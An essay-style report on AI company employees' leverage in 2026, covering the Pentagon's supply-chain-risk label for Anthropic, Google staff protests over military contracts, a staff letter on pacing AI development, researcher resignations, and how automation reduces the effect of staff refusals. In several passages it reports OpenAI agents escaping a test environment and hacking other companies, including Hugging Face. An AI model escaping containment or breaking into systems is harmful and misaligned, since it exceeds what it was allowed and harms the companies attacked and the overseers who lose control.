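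The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the label under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the label, partly because it didn't want judges to manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought that the company's actions, not its motives, mattered under the law.

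Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She has a good point, since sabotage relies on surprise and a customer who knows a supplier's limits in advance can buy elsewhere. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of most software companies.

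On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one, but bases this on only three major rulings for the executive that the court has reversed since 2018.

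For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but this ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. He complained on CNBC that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are much wider restrictions than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his remarks.

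### What a company can refuse that its staff can't

Anthropic estimates that the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Unlike an employee who resigns, a large company has other business to fall back on and can survive such a loss. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price when they listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, though they lost most of that gain by the next morning.

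Anthropic could invoke the First Amendment when Trump and Hegseth punished the company for its opinions, because the amendment restrains the government. It does not restrain private employers, so a Google engineer dismissed for the same opinions would have no First Amendment claim against Google.

Management also controls the product. When Anthropic writes a restriction into its contracts and trains Claude to follow it, the restriction applies even if no engineer notices what a customer is doing. Claude also took time to replace, which for a while gave Anthropic the same advantage over the Pentagon that scarce researchers have over a lab. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

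But Anthropic's executives decided which uses to refuse. An employee there who opposed all military work gained nothing from the dispute, and the executives could still settle with the Pentagon on terms their staff dislike. Anthropic also did not prevent the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms it wanted. Stan counts seven other companies, including Google, that accepted those terms.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also affect what Google's staff should ask for. Anthropic got into trouble because it wanted to supply the military while keeping control over some uses. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). If the ruling stands, Google might take a smaller legal risk by not selling to the Pentagon than by demanding a veto.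 It took no such risk in 2018, when it merely let a contract expire. The distinction is untested, though, since many defence contractors use Google's products.

### The case for working with the armed forces

AI that sorts intelligence quickly can warn soldiers of an attack, and a better model may be less likely to mistake a family car for a military vehicle. If the most capable labs refuse to help, the armed forces will still use AI, but perhaps a worse version. Other countries' armies are unlikely to wait. Someone who wants democracies to be able to defend themselves can reasonably think that Google's researchers should help.

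Even better models need to be deployed with care. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven and is hardly an opponent of military AI, has raised a concern similar to Kirsch's, questioning whether the Pentagon's rapid deployment allows enough rigorous testing.

The argument from democracy, which critics could also make against an ethics board, is harder to answer. Voters can remove the politicians who decide how a country fights, but not Anthropic's executives or the 600 employees who signed the Google letter. If every supplier imposed its own conditions, the rules of war would depend partly on which company won a contract. A supplier much more warlike than the public would be just as unaccountable, so people who like Anthropic's two exceptions should ask whether they would accept the same principle from a company they distrust. The military also has good reason to worry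 about a tool that might refuse an order halfway through an operation.

This is a strong argument against letting a company secretly control a weapon that the army depends on, but a weaker one against refusing to sell or to work. Democratic control of the armed forces doesn't give the government a claim on every engineer's labour, and even countries that conscript soldiers often make exceptions for conscientious objectors. A company that states its conditions openly before signing also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did.

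"Any lawful purpose" would be a more convincing standard if elected lawmakers had decided what was lawful. Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on rules for military AI, and that without new laws, Pentagon contracts could still have loopholes. The limits depend heavily on how the executive interprets older laws and on policies the Pentagon can change by itself. Voters also can't easily judge classified uses. Staff who accept the democratic argument could reasonably campaign for legislation rather than for a company veto.

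### Belfield's explanation in 2026

Belfield identifies five conditions that affect employees' bargaining power. Most of them have changed less than the different outcomes would suggest.

| Condition | Belfield's view in 2020 | Google in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's products | Sells mainly to consumers, so publicity hurts | Still true, but sales of cloud services and AI to governments matter more |
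| Structure of bargaining | No union, and confidentiality agreements limit what staff can say | No recognised union; some DeepMind staff have also signed a lifetime ban on criticism |
| Dependence on skilled staff | High | Still high for training new models, lower for installing existing ones |
| Labour market | Too few specialists, though more were in training | Labs still compete for the best, but most rivals have similar Pentagon contracts |
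| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong | Far fewer signatures, but a union campaign in London |

The share of employees who signed fell more sharply than the number of signatures, from nearly 5% to about 0.3%, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to about 190,000 by the end of 2025. This fits Belfield's warning that a larger community might be less united. But the 2026 signatories had much less time to collect names, and some of their colleagues may have kept quiet because of the Nimbus dismissals. Liguori told the BBC that people were afraid of retaliation. Fewer people protested openly, but the figures don't measure how many disagreed with the contract.

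Top researchers are still scarce enough to get high salaries and choose their employers, but this gives them less leverage when they protest against military work. In 2018 a Google engineer who disliked such work could threaten to join a competitor that did none. Now most of the obvious competitors have signed similar agreements. Anthropic is the main exception, though it has also supplied the military.

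Belfield's five conditions also leave out the customer's power to punish the company. He does discuss the government in an appendix, where he suggests that in 2018 officials and managers thought the decision involved only them and weren't prepared for employees to get involved. By 2026 they had eight years' experience of staff protests, and the Pentagon had shown what it would do to a company that refused its terms. We don't know how much this influenced Google's executives. Fortune points out that they can at least argue that refusing would have carried serious legal and business risks.

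The work also changed between 2018 and 2026. Maven needed engineers to adapt Google's AI to drone footage, and the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap could delay a product that didn't exist yet. By 2026, Google had built Gemini and needed only a few people to install and maintain it for the Pentagon. Like the engineers behind Microsoft's HoloLens, most researchers had finished their part before they knew about the contract, so they had little left to refuse.

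After organising a demonstration and seeing the petitions fail, Liguori concluded that Google still needs its staff to build the next model. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said on the news programme Democracy Now!, as quoted by HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

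## The 2026 staff letter on slowing AI, and the arguments over employee leverage

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the speed of AI development. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch signed it before they left Google. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the next day, and both companies slowed some of their own work that year. It is hard to tell how much the staff contributed, because Anthropic's chief executive was among the signatories and OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems.

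### What the signatories requested

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said there is a real risk that AI will then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. One such tool might be a reliable way to check that a rival country had limited its training runs. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes, and slowing it when institutions can't keep up.

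The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported the letter as a demand to slow AI, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it only concerns preparations. This wording let people with quite different opinions sign. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many staff want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence that they want to use it.

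akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, copied the list on the first day under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures, mostly from four companies:

| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Rough share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate |

The shares come from a slightly later count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, which thezvi reproduces. Trask took the employee numbers from LinkedIn. His Google figure is probably too high, because he seems to have compared signatories from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

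Nearly a quarter of the signatories listed on the first day withheld their names. Many of the rest were very senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

The endorsements required little of the companies, and neither committed the company to slowing anything. Anthropic was supporting a letter that its own chief executive had signed. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google did not immediately reply.

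### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, another signatory, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI, which he left in July. In a thread on X, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but admitted their fear in private.

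Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to develop advanced AI first. He was optimistic about agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

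Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's methods for controlling its models, replied that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He said the risk from present models was low. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best, so he endorsed Coxon's account of what researchers fear but not his whole verdict on the company.

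### What Congress and the White House did

The thread had more than 100 million views within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called it "highly concerning" the day after it was posted. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, soon called it "exhibit number 739" for a bill he supports, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from lab staff and included lawmakers who seldom speak about AI.

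The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation. That is too generous if the legislation is the bill Cruz said he was working on with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that Thune had said in late July that he had been working on that bill "for quite a while". Six House members had also proposed compulsory security audits in July. Coxon may have made such bills more urgent, but he didn't start them. California enacted a law on independent AI auditors the day after he resigned, too soon for him to have been the reason.

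Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI* describes how President Trump resisted, dismissing concerns about AI as a hoax and praising the companies' self-regulation. On 29 September technology leaders signed a document at the White House promising to police themselves, and five days later the administration announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate its dealings with the industry. Neither step is the international effort that the staff had requested.

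Many senior Democrats privately thought it better to wait until the next Congress before publishing a bill on frontier AI, according to a newsletter on Rep. Lieu's official website. Leicht wrote on 18 November that the main obstacle was that nobody had settled what pacing would mean in practice. He warned that unless someone works this out in advance, policymakers will hurriedly choose a flawed version.

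### How much of the slowdown staff caused

The obvious explanation for OpenAI's pause is a security breach rather than petitions. On 21 July, a week before the letter, the company revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On the day the letter came out, he said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

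In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote that two other things had convinced him to slow down. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises them as AI's growing role in building better AI and the Hugging Face incident. He didn't list pressure from staff, but executives don't often admit that their employees pushed them into something, so the omission doesn't prove much. However, he had signed the July letter himself and was probably moving towards a slowdown before Coxon left.

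Anthropic's measures in November are harder to explain by accidents alone. The company postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from improving models to safety work. Amodei said no safety incident, or credible worry about one, had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply may have made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to carry on as before, but Amodei may equally have hoped to persuade lawmakers and rivals by setting an example. Staff aren't known to have asked for these particular steps.

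The incidents probably did more than the staff to interrupt training, while the staff probably did more to get politicians' attention and gave some useful support to executives who already wanted to slow down. The two also helped each other, since Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between labs more viable. A lab that slowed down against its chief executive's wishes would be a much better test of employee leverage, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in that position.

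### What employees can do that others can't

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments often have reasons to rely on powerful technology companies rather than restrain them, because AI can strengthen a country's economy and army. Regulation alone is therefore unlikely to be enough, so Reis wants more attention to the people who build the systems. In this position paper, Reis proposes designing ways for AI workers to reflect on their work and act together, but hasn't yet tried them. Reis also accepts that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years.

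The best reason to listen to employees is still what they know. An outside auditor would probably never have reported that senior researchers are more frightened in private than in public. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said that concern tends to rise with seniority inside AI companies. But insiders know much more about some things than others. An engineer can know for certain that her lab skipped a test. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate about systems that don't exist yet, and a well-informed outsider might reasonably give a very different number. Politicians should take both kinds of claim seriously, but only one like the engineer's could settle a dispute.

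Employees also have rare skills, which Belfield thought helped them in 2018, and they can use those skills as leverage before they start a job. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This takes little effort and requires no strike. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what talented people want.

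Scarce skills give less leverage to someone who can't safely change jobs. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 American labour organisers in technology. They point out that a foreign worker on an H-1B visa depends on one employer for the right to stay, and they describe retaliation as increasingly common. Their interviewees included logistics and customer support workers as well as engineers, so the average experience may be worse than at a frontier lab. But a lab researcher on an H-1B visa depends on their employer in the same way.

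Staff can also act quickly. Senators were discussing Coxon's thread within a day, while Congress can spend years on a bill. But this kind of pressure mostly produces promises. By the time of Amodei's second essay, thezvi thought the labs were already giving embedded evaluators less access than they had promised in September, partly to protect their intellectual property. Quick action can also be mistaken, as when OpenAI's employees rallied to Altman in 2023 before seeing the board's evidence. Acting quickly is most useful for winning a short delay, so that somebody slower can check the facts.

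Employees can object to something dangerous that no law forbids, which is useful while Congress is still arguing over what to regulate. But staff at one lab can't stop another lab from overtaking it, as the July signatories said when they asked the government to help. Staff pressure therefore can't easily replace a rule that applies to everyone, though it can fill a gap in the law for a while.

### Shares, voters and the staff who want to go faster

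Employees often own part of the company they are supposed to restrain. They could lose a lot of money in a long pause, and since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, its staff can see daily how much. The usual reply is that hundreds of employees signed the July letter anyway, and that people like Daniel Kokotajlo have risked a fortune to speak. The signatures are the weaker evidence, because the letter set no date and envisaged limits on all frontier labs, so no signatory was agreeing to let a competitor get ahead.

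Employees who own shares also lose if a disaster ruins the company, so the shares don't make them indifferent to danger. But shares do encourage them to accept risks that would mainly harm other people, so a staff vote on whether to release a profitable model shouldn't be the only check.

No one elected these employees either. On this issue they are closer to the public than the White House is, since nearly eight in ten Americans want the development of powerful AI slowed or halted, according to Hindustan Times' article on Trump's strategy. But agreeing with voters on one issue is different from representing them, and staff might well disagree with most voters about military contracts. The signatories can reply that they asked a government to act rather than claiming the decision for themselves. Employees who strike to make their company cancel a lawful project can't make that argument.

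Judging representation by American voters alone would also be odd. Christian Ryan, a signatory from Anthropic, wrote that as a foreign national he saw a US-supported effort as "existential". People in other countries have no vote in American elections, but an accident would affect them too.

More power for employees could also make a lab less careful. By Trask's count, about 96% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed on the first evening. Many of them probably hadn't heard of the letter or had no strong opinion, but some certainly want AI to develop as fast as possible. They may believe it will cure diseases, or enjoy the work and the money. If staff elected half the directors, nobody could be sure how those directors would vote.

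This objection is strong against giving a majority of staff more control, and weak against protecting individuals. A cautious engineer can use a right of refusal to withdraw her own work, but a colleague who wants to go faster can't use it to force a release. Whistleblower protection is similar, because a report gives information to someone else, who then decides what to do. A union vote or a staff-elected board, however, could favor either slowing down or speeding up.

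### What happens when the cautious people leave

At least three signatories of the July letter (Coxon, Liguori and Kirsch) had left their labs by the end of October. If the most worried people keep resigning, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with what the company does. A manager who wants to skip a test will then meet less resistance, and recruits will know what kind of lab they are joining.

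Coxon got far more attention by leaving than he could have by signing another letter. Hubinger's support was valuable because he still worked at Anthropic and had something to lose. The most effective combination may be one person who leaves and another who stays and confirms the story. It can't work often, though, because the tenth such resignation will be less newsworthy than the first.

Some cautious people move to a lab they trust more instead of leaving the industry. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its approach to safety, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. Such moves help Anthropic's safety research, but they also concentrate the people most likely to object in one company. The signatures fit this pattern, with Anthropic having by far the highest share. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only lab that thezvi found "conspicuously missing".

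Staff pressure therefore tends to be greatest at the lab that needs it least. If it slows Anthropic but not xAI, a less careful company could take the lead. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Employees can respond by organising across companies. Google and OpenAI staff tried this in their joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, but both companies still reached agreements with the Pentagon. The July letter brought together staff from more labs, but it lacked support at the lab whose agreement would probably be hardest to get.

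The lab that slows down may also lose less ground than it fears, because its followers learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. If American labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would also lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. These estimates are rough, and the argument is weaker for competition within the United States, where a rival with models almost as good as Anthropic's has less to learn from them and would gain more from a pause.

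### How automation changes the effect of a refusal

All of these arguments assume that the lab needs its staff. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what happens as AI agents take over more of the work. Suppose a fraction *r* of the staff refuse to work on a project, agents do a fraction *a* of all the work, and managers can reassign a fraction *s* of the refused work to other people or to agents. Then

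output lost = r(1 − a)(1 − s)

The middle term is the share of the work that people do. The last is the share of refused work that nobody picks up.

| Staff refusing (*r*) | Work done by agents (*a*) | Refused work reassigned (*s*) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 25% | 15% |
| 20% | 60% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 4% |

In the last row, agents do most of the work and can also take over more of the work that objectors refuse. The same refusal reduces the lab's output by 4% instead of 15%. A 15% loss would then require 75% of the staff to refuse.

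The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone does an equal share of the human work, and all of it is equally valuable.
- Colleagues who take over refused tasks do them equally well and don't neglect their own.
- No single task holds up the rest. In reality, one expert who does 1% of the work might be able to delay the whole project.
- Agents carry on normally when the objectors stop.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people still supervise the agents. Suppose each person supervises an equal share of the agents' work, and that share also stops when the person refuses, unless a colleague takes it over. The loss is then r(1 − s), however much work the agents do. In the last row of the table, the loss would be 10% instead of 4%. Automation therefore weakens a refusal much less while agents need close supervision.

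The labs' own figures suggest that agents already do a good deal of the work, but none of these figures can be substituted directly for *a*. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. But writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide what to build and whether it works. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work Claude led.

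If 20% of staff refuse and managers reassign a quarter of their tasks, the formula gives a loss of about 11% with the lower of these two figures and 3% with the higher one.

OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI would still have a serious problem if the people who intervene refused to work.

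Automation could also weaken the argument from inside knowledge. If five people and many AI agents do the work that fifty people did, far fewer employees will see a worrying result. A manager who wants to hide it will have fewer people to persuade, and can more easily guess who reported it. The remaining five would each be harder to replace, so they could be very powerful if they acted together. But a company would probably choose people it trusted for those jobs.

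Some proposals for slowing AI would also preserve employees' leverage, although that isn't their purpose. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each new model before using it for research into the capabilities of the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legal limits on AI that builds its own successor. La Nación describes these as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from doing so without human involvement. As long as the law required human involvement in that work, employees could still refuse to take part.

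Staff who want a contractual right to refuse work have good reason to negotiate soon. The share of research that Anthropic says Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. A contested union recognition case at DeepMind could last until late 2027, and even if the staff win the right to bargain, the lab might need them much less by then.
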